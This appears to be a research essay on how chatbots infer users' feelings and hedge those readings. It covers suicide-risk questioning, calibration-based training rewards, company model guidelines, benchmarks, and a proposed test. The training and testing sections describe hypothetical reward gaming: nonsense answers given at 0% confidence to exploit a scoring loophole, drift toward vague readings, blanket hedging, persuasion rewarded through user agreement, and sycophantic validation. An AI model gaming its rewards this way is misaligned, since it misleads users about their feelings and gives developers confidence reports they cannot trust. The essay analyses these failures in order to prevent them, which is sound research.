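Asking directly about suicide lets a model act on a possibility without asserting it. The evidence is against the common fear that the question could plant the idea. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* combined 13 studies and found no significant harm from asking. *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* combined 18 and found small reductions in suicidal thoughts afterwards, nearly twice as large in adolescents as in adults. National Elf Service's *Asking preadolescents about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts* describes a study in which repeatedly screening children aged 8 to 12 had no harmful effect either.

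The question may not have caused the reductions, because people who are at a low point when a study begins often improve anyway. The participants had also agreed to take part in research, and they weren't asked unexpectedly while complaining about their manager. These studies are good evidence that a chatbot's question won't make a user suicidal, but they don't show whether an unexpected question makes users feel misunderstood or less inclined to confide.

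The wording of questions matters as much as the wording of statements about feelings. McCabe, Sterno and colleagues (2017), in *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?*, screened recordings of 319 psychiatric appointments in Britain and found 83 questions about suicidal thoughts. Three quarters of the questions invited a "no", as in "No thoughts of harming yourself?" Patients answered "no" to 66% of those and "yes" to 10%. When questions invited a "yes", such as "Do you feel life is not worth living?", patients answered "no" to 43% and "yes" to 38%.

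McCabe and colleagues conclude that negative wording biases answers towards "no" but that positive wording doesn't bias them towards "yes". The conclusion about negative wording is plausible, though the psychiatrists chose their own wording and may have sensed which patients were at risk. The conclusion about positive wording is weaker. It rests on a roughly even split between "yes" and "no" answers to only 21 questions, and the study had no independent check on which answers were true.

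About a quarter of the patients answered neither yes nor no. One was crying and said she would like it all to stop sometimes. Her psychiatrist kept asking closed questions until she gave a clear "no" about having harmed herself, then moved on to other symptoms. A chatbot that needs a yes or a no to fill in a risk category could easily repeat this mistake. It would do better to ask what she meant by wanting it all to stop.

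A direct question about suicide still reveals that the model has inferred a possible risk. "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" would be a startling reply to "My sister got the job I applied for. Good for her." If the user had added that they couldn't see the point of anything any more, the model could quote those words and ask whether they include thoughts of suicide. The user can then see the reason for the question and easily say they only meant job applications.

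Clinicians built a similar balance into VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. The test scores detecting a possible risk separately from confirming it with clarifying questions (*VERA-MH*, 2026). A chatbot should ask at least one clear, direct question when there is reason to, but it loses marks for asking unnecessary questions and for repeating questions when nothing suggests a greater risk (*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, 2026).

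A user's answer to a question about suicidal thoughts doesn't settle whether they are at risk. Mad in America's *Meta-Analysis Finds Asking About Suicidal Thoughts Does Not Predict Suicide* reports on a review of 70 studies in which stated suicidal thoughts were only weakly associated with later suicide. If the user says no, the model should accept the answer and return to the subject they raised. It shouldn't tell them they are in denial, but it should remain cautious about dangerous requests and ask again if they write something new that raises concern.

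## How models could be trained to hedge their readings

To decide whether to state a user's feeling, hedge or ask, a model needs a calibrated probability and wording that conveys it. Corrections applied after training, like those Inoshita and colleagues tried, can lower a model's confidence overall but can't teach it which messages are hard to read. Training could do more. Researchers have trained models on emotion labels for years, but they have tested the newer methods, which reward accurate confidence, careful wording and useful questions, mostly on facts, mathematics and writing tasks.

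### Learning from readers and from writers

Training on majority votes teaches a model to be certain. Suppose 60 of 100 readers call a message sad and 40 call it envious. Training usually tries to minimise cross-entropy:

L = −Σₖ pₖ ln qₖ

Here pₖ is the target share for emotion k and qₖ is the probability the model gives it. If the target is the majority label, p is 1 for sadness and 0 for envy, and the loss keeps falling until the model gives sadness 100%. If the target is the label distribution, p is 0.6 for sadness and 0.4 for envy, and the loss is lowest, at 0.67, when the model's probabilities match those shares. With that target, a model that gives sadness 95% has a loss of 1.23.

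Small panels of readers are less of a problem for training than for measuring disagreement. Five readers tend to understate how divided the population is, but the share of them who choose each emotion is right on average. A model trained on thousands of similar texts with a few votes each can therefore learn roughly how the population splits, as long as it doesn't memorise the votes on particular texts. Developers only have to keep the individual votes instead of merging them.

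Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2016) used this method in *Emotion Distribution Learning from Texts* to train a model to predict mixtures of emotions. In the comparison by Inoshita and colleagues, the RoBERTa model trained on GoEmotions labels came much closer to the spread of human labels than the untuned chatbot models did.

But votes from readers only teach a model what readers think. If 60% of readers see sadness in a certain kind of message and only 30% of its writers report it, a model trained on readers' votes will learn 60%, while one trained on writers' labels would learn 30%. The model can learn a probability even though each writer supplies only one label per message. If 100 people send the sister message and 45 of them label it "disappointed", the model's loss is lowest when it gives disappointment a probability of 45%.

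Researchers have trained models on labels from the writers themselves, though only for prediction. The teams in the competition on service workers' essays predicted the workers' own ratings, and DepressLLM learned from people's answers to a depression questionnaire. Nobody appears to have used such labels to train how a chatbot words its replies.

Author labels are expensive, and estimating a share near 45% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 380 of them. Li and colleagues collected 729 labelled posts from 123 people, enough for one or two kinds of message. A model can learn across different kinds of message, so it may not need 380 labels for each. Developers could also start with plentiful observer labels and use a smaller set of author labels to correct for the difference between readers and writers.

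Privacy is a harder problem. People are probably least willing to give researchers the messages they type to a chatbot at two in the morning, and those who agree to share them may differ from those who refuse. Public posts in which writers name their own feelings, like those Shu and colleagues used, avoid the privacy problem but leave out people who can't name what they feel or wouldn't say so in public. A model trained only on such posts would have the least data on some of the users it is most likely to misread.

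### Rewarding accurate confidence

Much of a chatbot's later training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a numerical reward for each answer and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, point out a flaw in the usual reward for training models to reason, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Because a lucky guess scores the same as a well-founded answer, and admitting ignorance scores the same as a confident mistake, this reward encourages the model to guess and gives it no incentive to report its doubts.

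A reward based on the Brier score changes this. Suppose a reading is right 60% of the time. If the model states a confidence of 0.60, its expected loss is

0.6 × (1 − 0.60)² + 0.4 × (0.60)² = 0.24

If it states 0.95, the expected loss is

0.6 × (1 − 0.95)² + 0.4 × (0.95)² = 0.3625

If a reading has probability p of being right and the model outputs confidence q, the expected loss is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Changing q affects only the second term, which is zero when q equals p. Understating confidence increases the loss as much as overstating it by the same amount. If p is 0.6, outputs of 0.25 and 0.95 have the same expected loss because both differ from p by 0.35. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if honest confidence gives the best expected score.

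The Brier score has a loophole when the model also chooses the answer. A model could respond to the sister message with "You're thinking about volcanoes", state 0% confidence and have a loss of practically zero. Damani and colleagues close the loophole by adding back the reward for being correct:

R = o − (q − o)²

The outcome o is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If the model states its true probability p of being correct, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². That is about 0.20 for "disappointed", at 45%, and 0 for the volcanoes. The model therefore does best by giving the most probable answer and stating that answer's true probability.

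Not every proper scoring rule works in this role. The logarithmic score can penalise a confident mistake without limit. If it replaces the Brier term, a reading with an accurately stated 45% chance of being right earns 0.45 − 0.69 = −0.24 on average, which is worse than the zero for a deliberately nonsensical answer, such as "volcanoes", given with 0% confidence. A reading has to be about 65% likely to be right before it scores higher than the nonsense. Many trivia answers would be that reliable, but the models that Li and colleagues tested matched writers' labels only 38% of the time.

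Damani and colleagues tested their reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers combine facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the relevant paragraphs from a third of the examples and both from another third, so the model had to learn to notice when it lacked evidence. A chatbot reading a two-line message has to notice the same thing. The table also gives averages for six other question sets, ranging from trivia to graduate-level science, that the model had not trained on.

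| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other questions | ECE, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The calibrated model also learned to distinguish its better answers from its worse ones. Given a random pair of HotpotQA answers, one correct and one wrong, it was more confident in the correct one 69% of the time. The model rewarded only for correctness did this 50% of the time, no better than chance. Many of the corrections that Wang and colleagues applied after training brought average confidence in line with accuracy without adding this ability.

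Calibration transferred only partly to new questions, where confidence and accuracy still differed by 21 points on average. The difference between answering science questions and inferring a stranger's feelings is larger than any tested in this experiment. In a separate experiment on mathematics, the method cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.26 to 0.10. A variant that first learned from written examples of uncertainty analysis was the best calibrated, but its accuracy on other subjects fell considerably.

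*RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same combination of correctness and the Brier score, but also uses the confidence a model states while it is still reasoning. This might suit emotional readings, since a model could consider envy, relief and pride before settling on an overall confidence level. Like its predecessor, though, it needs a correct answer to score against.

What a model learns about reading feelings depends on whose judgment counts as correct. If developers score the confidence of the model in the earlier example against observers' labels, it will learn to state 85% confidence in readings that only 60% of writers accept.

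The reward for correctness also favours vague readings, because a chatbot that volunteers a reading can choose how specific to be, unlike one answering a trivia question. "You have mixed feelings about this" might be right 90% of the time and score 0.81, four times as much as "You're disappointed". A model that optimised this reward freely would drift towards statements that fit nearly everyone. Developers could prevent this by making the model choose from a fixed list of emotions during training, or by rewarding specific readings more.

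### From a number to a sentence

A calibrated model still has to learn to express its confidence in words, because companies don't necessarily want it to give users a number. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, tells them to use everyday phrases such as "I think" or "It might be" by default, and to quantify their uncertainty only if asked.

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to train a model's wording. The model writes a passage, and a second model uses it to assign probabilities to the answers to a related question. A proper scoring rule compares those probabilities with the correct answer, and the score becomes the first model's reward, so the first model does well only if its wording leads the second to the right degree of belief. With this training, Llama 2 7B became better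 calibrated than comparison models of similar accuracy, including on scientific questions and biographies that it had not trained on.

In *LACIE* (2024), Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal used a simpler listener that accepts or rejects each answer based on how confident it sounds. They trained a model to word its answers so that the listener would accept correct ones and reject wrong ones. When people replaced the listener, they accepted 47% fewer of the trained model's wrong answers and about as many of its correct ones. Both studies used factual questions.

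This kind of training could catch claims about feelings that a count of hedging words would miss. Suppose a listener reads "Being hurt like this is hard" and estimates the chance that the user is hurt. It will probably estimate about 95%, because the sentence presupposes the hurt. If the true chance is 45%, the expected Brier loss is 0.50. After "Maybe that stung a little", the listener might estimate 60%, and the loss would be 0.27. The same test would penalise "You're not broken" if it raised the listener's estimate of the chance that the user had felt broken.

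The listener should see the reply without the user's message. Otherwise it could judge the user's emotion directly from "Good for her" and ignore how the model worded its reading, so the reward would not train the model's wording. The listener also has to interpret hedges roughly as people do. Rathi and colleagues found that people's interpretations vary between readers and between languages, so developers would need to check the listener against real readers in each language.

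Even a good listener standing in for the user can't check "You're hurt" against the user's feelings, as the user can. Training on strangers' conclusions therefore teaches a model how strong a claim it is making, but little about how much that claim will influence the person it describes.

### Learning when to ask

Rewarding each reply separately tends to undervalue questions, because their benefit comes later. If a correct assertion scores 1 and a wrong one scores −3, as before, telling the writer of the sister message that they are disappointed scores −1.2 on average. Suppose asking first is a small nuisance, scored at −0.1, and the answer lets the model make a statement that is right 90% of the time. The whole exchange then scores an average of 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.5. If the reward covered only the question, the model would receive −0.1.

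In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) simulated how users who meant different things by an ambiguous question would answer a request for clarification, and scored the request by the answers the model could then give. Models trained this way answered better than models trained on judgements of single replies. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to longer conversations about documents, code and mathematics, again with simulated users. In a test with 201 people, this training raised user satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time users spent by 10.4%.

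A reward of this kind should also teach a model when not to ask about feelings. If a user only wants to know when the next train leaves, the answer to "How do you feel about the cancellation?" wouldn't change the reply, so asking only lowers the reward by 0.1. The earlier rule for choosing between stating and asking assumed that the value of a question was already known, but a model can estimate it from the rest of the conversation.

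No published study appears to have trained a chatbot to ask about feelings this way, and simulated users are a weaker substitute here than in the original experiments. A simulated user who asks about a football team has one team in mind and can name it, but a real user may not know whether they are envious, may say "I'm fine" to end the subject, or may get tired of being asked. If every simulated user answers promptly and truthfully, the model will learn to ask too often. Some users who say yes to "Are you jealous?" will also just be agreeing with the suggestion, which would make the question look more informative than it was.

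### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Companies also guide models with written principles, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the Spec describes the behaviour the company wants, not how to train models to produce it. OpenAI lists calibrated expression of uncertainty among the behaviours that often need their own training techniques and fail in their own ways. A company that writes a rule about hedging therefore still has to train the model to follow it.

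The October 2025 text includes a rule of thumb that a model should express uncertainty whenever this would, or should, affect what the user does, and more explicitly when the stakes are high. OpenAI ranks answers from best to worst as confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, and confident and wrong. A hedge therefore makes a right answer worse and a wrong answer better, as in the calculations above. The ranking has no numbers, so it can't be used to work out how sure a model must be before dropping the hedge.

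Under a separate guideline, models should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. A model can also state its assumption and let the user correct it. The examples are practical, such as which Rochester a user means when asking about colleges, or whether a nurse is a woman. It would be natural to apply the guideline to feelings too, though the text doesn't do so.

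OpenAI comes closest to a rule about inferring users' emotions in its mental health guidance, where it tells models to acknowledge users' feelings but avoid "pretending to know what the user is going through". Models should also avoid giving diagnoses and never change the subject or quit the conversation.

The sample replies that OpenAI approves in the document show how hard this is to apply. One user writes that they are a little lonely tonight, and the reply repeats their word and asks what would help most, which accepts the feeling without guessing the need. Another has cheated on their girlfriend, and the reply suggests "uncertainty, guilt, or even fear", a guess hedged with alternatives. A third announces, with many exclamation marks, that they are going to be a lawyer, and the reply includes "you must be feeling great right now". That is very likely true, but a model that learned the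 phrase without the reason for it could easily use it with someone who has got into law school and dreads going.

The October 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec puts more weight on working out what people want. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need to understand human intentions and values, beyond the instructions they receive. This gives models more occasion to read users, or at least their needs. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), models should be truthful about what they are uncertain of under the new text, which also explains how past conversations and memories should inform their view of a user's intentions. The revision also removes most of the detailed guidance on style.

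The revision also warns, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines that person's agency. The model may consider how the user would respond after more thought, but must not treat its prediction as a decision the user has already made. The passage is about choices, such as whether to send an angry email, but its logic also applies well to feelings. To avoid misreading a user's feelings, a model has to predict what the user would accept on reflection, and that prediction is still the model's own.

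The guidance on context partly conflicts with this. Mowshowitz summarises it as telling models not to overgeneralise from what they know about a user, and to use that knowledge silently or naturally where possible. A model can silently apply a remembered preference for metric units, but it should not silently rely on an old note that the user was lonely, because the user would have no chance to correct it. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. For emotional readings, the useful examples would be borderline cases, such as two similar messages of which only one justifies naming a feeling.

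Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models relies more on character and judgement than OpenAI's document does. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and to convey its beliefs with neither more nor less confidence than it has, which rules out needless hedging as well as overconfidence. Anthropic also wants Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, to ask when something is truly ambiguous, and to care about users' long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic. These are general principles, and a developer would still have to work out how they apply to "Good for her".

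### How training can go wrong

Companies commonly train chatbots on people's choices between pairs of replies, and those preferences can undo much of this. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined such data in *Relying on the Unreliable* and found that people tended to prefer replies without expressions of uncertainty. The bias may be stronger for replies about feelings, given how much users value a chatbot that seems to understand them. Someone comparing "That must have hurt so much" with "Did that hurt, or was it more of a relief?" may find the first warmer, but they can't tell whether it is true unless they wrote the user's message themselves.

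Having people judge replies to messages they wrote would help, particularly if they record their feelings before seeing any reply. Developers could then score warmth and accuracy separately. A single preference rating combines the two, so a warm reply can rate well even if it misreads the person's feelings.

A model can also learn to hedge everything. This will happen if raters punish confident mistakes heavily but give a correct reading full marks however it is worded, because hedging then never lowers the score. In the earlier calculation, plain statements were sometimes the best choice only because hedging a correct reading lowered the score. OpenAI applies a similar penalty in one of its examples, where a model gets a mark for minor issues because it adds "If I remember correctly" to a correct answer it has memorised.

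Rewards based on a listener's conclusions discourage blanket hedging too. In the earlier example, half of a model's readings had a 90% chance of being right and half had a 40% chance. The listener's average Brier loss is at best about 0.23 if the model opens every reading with "it sounds like", but can fall to about 0.17 if it uses the phrase only for the 40% half. Training data also need plenty of messages in which users state their feelings outright, so that a model learns to answer "I'm devastated" without hedging.

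The easiest reward to collect would be whether users agree with a reading, because every conversation supplies it, but it is badly biased. Suppose a reading is right for 45% of users, and 95% of them confirm it. If 40% of the others also agree, out of politeness or because the word seems plausible once they read it, total agreement is 65%. A model rewarded for matching its stated confidence to that figure will become 20 points overconfident. If bolder wording persuades 60% of the misread users instead, agreement rises to 76%, and the model gets a higher reward for being more persuasive, even though its readings are no more accurate.

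A better signal comes from users who describe their feelings before the model has suggested anything. An app could occasionally invite a user to pick a few words for how they feel, or to decline, before showing the reply. The invitation would annoy some users and might influence the answers of others, and developers would need permission to train on the answers. But developers could use a few thousand of them to estimate how much users' ordinary agreement with the model's readings overstates its accuracy, and give that agreement less weight in training.

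## How to test whether a model hedges its readings well

A test of hedging has to compare how sure a reply sounds with what the user felt. Existing tests mostly measure other things, such as whether a model can pick the right emotion label or whether its replies seem supportive. Two recent datasets come closer because they include users' own reports of how they felt.

### What existing tests score

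Emotion classification tests require the model to choose a label, so it can't decline to guess, and researchers never see how it would word its guess to the user. A model that picks "sadness" gets the same score whether it would write "You're heartbroken" or "Was that hard to hear?" Emotional intelligence tests have the same gap. Tasks on annotator disagreement do measure doubt, by comparing the model's spread of labels with that of human readers. But a model could match a 60–40 split between sadness and envy exactly and still tell the user flatly that they are sad.

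Skill at recognising emotion is also an imperfect guide to skill at writing about it. In *Disentangling Emotion Understanding and Generation in Large Language Models* (Jafari, Lefever and Hoste, 2026), five models labelled the emotions in transcripts of YouTube monologues, then rewrote the transcripts to convey a given emotion. Recognition and self-consistency scores correlated at about 0.95 with each other, but at only 0.73 with rewriting quality. Five models are too few for precise correlations, and rewriting a film review is quite different from telling a person what they feel.

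Empathy benchmarks score whole replies, and a confident misreading can still score well. *HEART* (2026) has judges pick the more supportive of two replies to each of 300 dialogues. One of its five criteria gives credit for "naming what feels heavy", but the judges see only the dialogue, so they can't know whether it did feel heavy. *When Seekers Are Hard to Help* (2026) scores whether the user's mood improves during the conversation, but a comforting misreading could also improve it. OpenAI's distress benchmarks concern crises and leave out everyday readings.

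A few tests score hedging, but only as a matter of style. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) includes a 0 to 4 scale that rewards phrases such as "I think" and "it seems". "It seems you might be sad" would score well on it even as a reply to "I'm devastated". Fong and colleagues weighted each interpretation by how firmly the model endorsed it, giving one third to a possibility, two thirds to a preferred explanation and one to high certainty. These weights can show that a model is becoming firmer, but not whether it should be, because the episodes are invented and have no true explanation.

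Tests of whether models ask clarifying questions mostly use requests for information. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models often recognise an ambiguous query when asked to judge it, but rarely ask for clarification when they are just given the query. If they treat messages about feelings the same way, asking a model whether a message is ambiguous will reveal little about how it would reply. A useful test has to be based on replies the model writes when nobody has mentioned uncertainty.

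### Tests that ask the users

In *SENSE-7*, Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) had people rate chatbot replies in their own conversations. They recruited employees of a large technology company and randomly assigned each to one of four chatbots built on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or Llama 2. Participants used their chatbot whenever they wanted help over about four weeks. About 44% of the conversations were practical tasks, such as writing, and the rest concerned personal or work problems.

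After each conversation, participants rated every reply for empathy, from "very poor" to "very good". They gave an overall rating and one for each of seven dimensions, including whether the chatbot understood their feelings and whether it showed interest in their situation. The 109 people who completed the study contributed 695 conversations.

Participants' comments often criticised chatbots for making assumptions instead of asking. One participant typed "simple steps to adopt", meaning leadership skills, and got advice about adopting a child. They told the chatbot it should have asked. Another wanted a plan for losing weight before a week's backpacking and had to give feedback four times to get one. They wrote that follow-up questions "never really occurred during the conversation". Someone in conflict with a close friend got a list of five solutions and felt the chatbot had given a general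 answer to a personal question.

Participants didn't want only questions, though. One had described struggling to support their family, and praised a reply that began "It sounds like you're facing a lot of pressure" as "spot on". The comments were optional, and several complaints were more about misunderstood requests than misread feelings. In the ratings, conversations with at least one poorly rated reply scored about 0.66 points lower overall on the five-point scale, after allowing for the chatbot, the topic and differences between participants.

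SENSE-7 doesn't record whether each claim about a user's feelings was true, but participants rated their mood before every conversation, so researchers could check a claim such as "you're anxious" against those ratings. The scale has only ten items, which don't include envy or relief.

In *AttuneBench*, Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) asked users to judge how chatbots handled uncertainty about their feelings. Eleven American adults had 200 conversations with chatbots on assigned topics, such as debt, dating and pets, and tagged their own emotions as they went. They then answered yes-or-no questions about each reply, including whether it made an assumption beyond what they had said, expressed appropriate uncertainty about their feelings, or revised an earlier assumption. They recorded both what the reply had done and what they would have preferred.

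The questions are good, but the benchmark uses them to score newer models on predicting the participants' answers. A model can correctly predict that a participant wanted more doubt and still write "You're devastated" in its own reply. The newer models also draft replies, but another model grades these for general quality, emotional appropriateness, helpfulness and tone, and doesn't check their claims about the user. Participants could also revise their emotion tags after the conversation, when the chatbot's words might already have influenced them.

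The models were poor at predicting the participants' tags, with F1 scores from 0.11 to 0.14. This is partly because the tags come from a standard mood questionnaire whose ten negative words include "jittery" and "hostile" but not "sad", "lonely" or "disappointed". With partial credit for near misses, the models averaged 0.31 for participants without a mental health diagnosis and 0.20 for those with one. Only five participants had a diagnosis, so a few individuals could account for the difference, but a test limited to people without a diagnosis could not detect it at all.

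### A proposed test

The test below is a proposal. It borrows parts from existing studies, but nobody appears to have run it as a whole.

1. People write a message that they really want to send to a chatbot. Before they see any reply, they privately record what they feel, in their own words and on a list that includes "nothing much" and "I don't know". They also record what they want from the reply.
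2. The model replies freely. Its instructions don't mention emotions or uncertainty.
3. Trained raters mark every reading in the reply, including any that the reply presupposes or implies.
4. Listeners who see the reply but not the message estimate how sure it sounds of each reading, from 0% to 100%.
5. The next day, still without having seen the reply, the writers go through a shuffled list of statements such as "I felt hurt" and mark those that were true of them when they wrote. Some statements come from the reply to their own message and the others, the decoys, from replies to other people.
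6. Researchers score each reading against the private record. The writer's answers from step 5 settle doubtful cases, such as whether "hurt" fits someone who wrote "let down".

Writers write the message before making the record so that the record can't influence what they write. They wait a day because the definition of a misreading requires that they have time to reflect. The decoys show how readily people accept a plausible statement that wasn't made about them.

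For step 3, researchers could adapt the rules in *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) for finding every mental state that one party in a chat attributes to the other. Raters copy out the shortest passage that shows the attribution and note whether it is explicit or implied. Hedged and negated statements count as attributions. Two trained raters agreed closely on 30 test messages, with a Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure of agreement, of 0.93. In simulated conversations, about 75% of the chatbots' messages attributed some mental state to the user, so researchers should have plenty of examples to work with.

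These rules would need to exclude attributions that have nothing to do with feelings, such as "It sounds like you have a great plan already". They would also need to cover advice about what the user can do, such as "take a breath" or a crisis number that makes sense only if the user is in danger.

Some readings, such as those that lead a model to withhold criticism, don't appear in the reply. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) looked for hidden assumptions by asking models for their three most likely accounts of the user. On the social sycophancy datasets, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the answers. Researchers could collect such accounts alongside the replies but should score them separately, because users never see them and a model's account may not match what shaped its reply.

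For step 4, *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) offers a starting point. In that study, people annotated answers that ranged from highly confident to a refusal to reply. The answers were about facts, such as a pianist's age when he played at the White House, so an automatic listener would need similar examples about feelings. Until such a listener exists, researchers could average several people's estimates.

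#### An example with ten readings

Suppose the test finds these ten readings in a model's replies to ten people, none of whom had named the feeling or need in their message.

| Wording in the reply | Private record | Confidence heard | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You're disappointed." | Relieved | 95% | No |
| "You must be exhausted." | Exhausted | 90% | Yes |
| "What you need is a rest." | Wants advice about rent | 95% | No |
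| "Being this lonely is hard." | Lonely | 90% | Yes |
| "Your anger makes sense." | Worried, not angry | 95% | No |
| "You're not a failure." | Bored | 70% | No |
| "You may be nervous about the results." | Nervous | 50% | Yes |
| "It sounds like you're proud of her." | Proud | 70% | Yes |
| "Maybe that stung a little." | Slightly hurt | 60% | Yes |
| "Part of you might be relieved." | Sad | 50% | No |

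The replies convey an average confidence of 76.5%, but only five of the ten readings are right, so the model is overconfident by 26.5 points. Its Brier score is 0.40, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by sounding 50% sure of all ten readings, even though that would have given the user no information about which were right.

The model also hedges the wrong readings. It hedged the last four, sounding 57.5% sure to listeners on average, but three of them are right. It sounded 89% sure of the other six on average, but only two are right. Counting hedging words would show that the model hedged 40% of its readings but would not reveal this mismatch.

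The model presupposes or implies three of the readings, those about loneliness, anger and failure. If raters had marked only direct statements, its measured overconfidence would have been about 16 points.

Ten readings are far too few to judge a model, since five right out of ten is compatible with a true accuracy from about 20% to 80%. A usable estimate would take several hundred readings, and more if many came from the same people.

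### Measures that prevent gaming

A model could avoid every error by never offering a reading of the user's emotions. The test should therefore also report how often the model offers one. It should report this rate separately for people who wanted their feelings acknowledged and people who only wanted information, such as a train time, because frequent readings are intrusive for the second group. A model could also avoid errors by constantly asking questions, so raters should check whether the answer to each question changed what the model said next.

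Vague readings are safe too, because of the Barnum effect. The decoys from step 5 provide a measure of how informative a reading is. If a share s of the other writers accept the same statement as true of themselves, a correct reading conveys

I = −log₂ s

bits of information about the user. If 80% of the others accept "I had mixed feelings", getting it right conveys about 0.3 bits. If 10% accept "I was envious", getting it right conveys about 3.3. A model that improves its accuracy by retreating to statements that fit everyone would show a fall on this measure.

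Researchers can test whether a model is firm when it should be by sending it pairs of messages in which only one states the emotion. One might say "My dad died this morning", and the other "My dad died this morning and I'm devastated". The reply to the second should express near certainty that the user is devastated, without weakening the word to something like "upset". A model that hedges in both replies has learned to hedge by habit, even when the user has stated the feeling.

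Testing whether a model gives up a rejected reading takes a longer conversation. After seeing the model's reply, writers respond however they like, and raters check the model's next few replies for any reading the writer rejected. A model can apologise for a reading and still assume it's true, as in "Sorry, I misread that. Jealousy can be hard to admit." Similarly, when one SENSE-7 participant told the chatbot that its seven suggestions were overwhelming, it apologised and sent three more. The participant commented that they would have felt invalidated if a person had done this.

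Many users won't bother to correct the model, so researchers should add scripted corrections such as "No, I really am pleased for her". *Towards Emotion Consistency Analysis of Large Language Models in Emotional Conversational Contexts* (2026) describes a related test that measured how often models disagreed with false claims about what a help-seeker felt. The models did badly, especially on moderate emotions. They may be even worse at giving up their own claims, since models are more confident in answers that appear to be theirs.

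Researchers should publish these measures separately. In AttuneBench, the eleven models' combined scores ranged only from 50.1 to 54.3 out of 100. Claude Opus 4.7 came second or close to it overall, yet it was the best at predicting which reply a participant would prefer and the worst at predicting how they wanted the chatbot to behave. A single hedging score could hide similar differences, for example if a model is well calibrated but never revises a mistaken reading.

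### Why ratings and model judges can't set the standard

User satisfaction is a poor standard, though the easiest to apply, because it barely distinguishes being understood from having a pleasant conversation. In SENSE-7, participants' ratings of individual replies on the seven dimensions were almost interchangeable, with a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of how consistently items move together) of 0.96. When Suh and colleagues averaged the ratings by conversation, 90% of the conversations averaged "good" or "very good". Users' agreement with a reading is no better as a standard, since some users accept whatever feeling the model suggests.

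*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much people can miss when they rate replies. The researchers had GPT-5.6 reply to Reddit posts in three versions, one by default, one as a friend and one as a therapist. The friend version agreed more with the poster's view of events, while the therapist version offered more alternative views. Yet 94 members of the public rated the three versions about equally helpful, at 2.7 to 2.9 out of 4. When asked to look for endorsement of the poster's view, they found only 18 of the 30 instances that two clinically trained raters had both marked. They were judging replies to strangers, and people reading replies to their own messages might notice more, or less if they welcome the agreement.

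Model judges are cheap and consistent, but their consistency can mislead. Chi and colleagues used judges from two companies, Alibaba and Anthropic. When rating endorsement, the judges agreed with each other more (a weighted kappa of 0.75) than with the average of the two trained raters (0.63 and 0.65). Disagreement between the trained raters, whose kappa was only 0.40, probably explains part of the difference. But the judges may also share tendencies, which would make a second judge a weaker check than it seems.

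Habits that a judge shares with the model matter most when the judge decides whether a reading is true. Suppose 40 of a model's 100 readings are right. A judge that makes the same inferences accepts those 40 and also 42 of the 60 wrong ones, such as a reading of envy in a message about a sister's job, so the model appears to be 82% accurate. Models also struggle to predict users' reactions. When Suh and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict participants' empathy ratings from the transcripts, it chose the right level 48.7% of the time, barely more than the 47% it would have got by always answering "very good".

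A model is better suited to finding readings, since the evidence is in the reply. Yan and colleagues used a judge that matched their trained raters' agreed labels 95% of the time. A model could do most of step 3, with people checking a sample, but only the writer's record can show whether a reading was true.

### A randomised trial

The test would show whether a model's confidence is justified, but not how confident wording affects people. Measuring that effect requires a trial, which could begin in the same way, with a real message and a private record. Researchers save the model's one reading, then randomly assign the participant to one of three versions of the reply. The versions are identical except for one sentence, which is "You're disappointed" in the confident version, "You may be disappointed" in the hedged version, and "How do you feel about it?" in the questioning version.

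Saving the reading first lets researchers study misreadings without deliberately giving anyone a false one, because the model will make enough mistakes on its own. Participants in the questioning group also have a saved reading, though they never see it. Researchers can therefore compare the people the model misread in each of the three groups, since only the wording differed.

The main outcome would be whether misread participants adopt the model's word. The next day, participants would describe in their own words how they felt when they wrote, and raters who don't know their group would compare these descriptions with the private record. If 20% of misread participants adopt a confident wrong word and 10% adopt a hedged one, detecting the difference with 80% power takes about 200 misread participants in each group. If the model misreads half of the participants, the three groups need a total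 of about 1,200.

The trial would also measure distress, whether participants felt understood, whether they corrected the model and how much more they told it. The confident version could do better on these measures, because people it reads correctly may feel better understood. The trial should report results for correct readings as well as incorrect ones, since the case for hedging depends on both.

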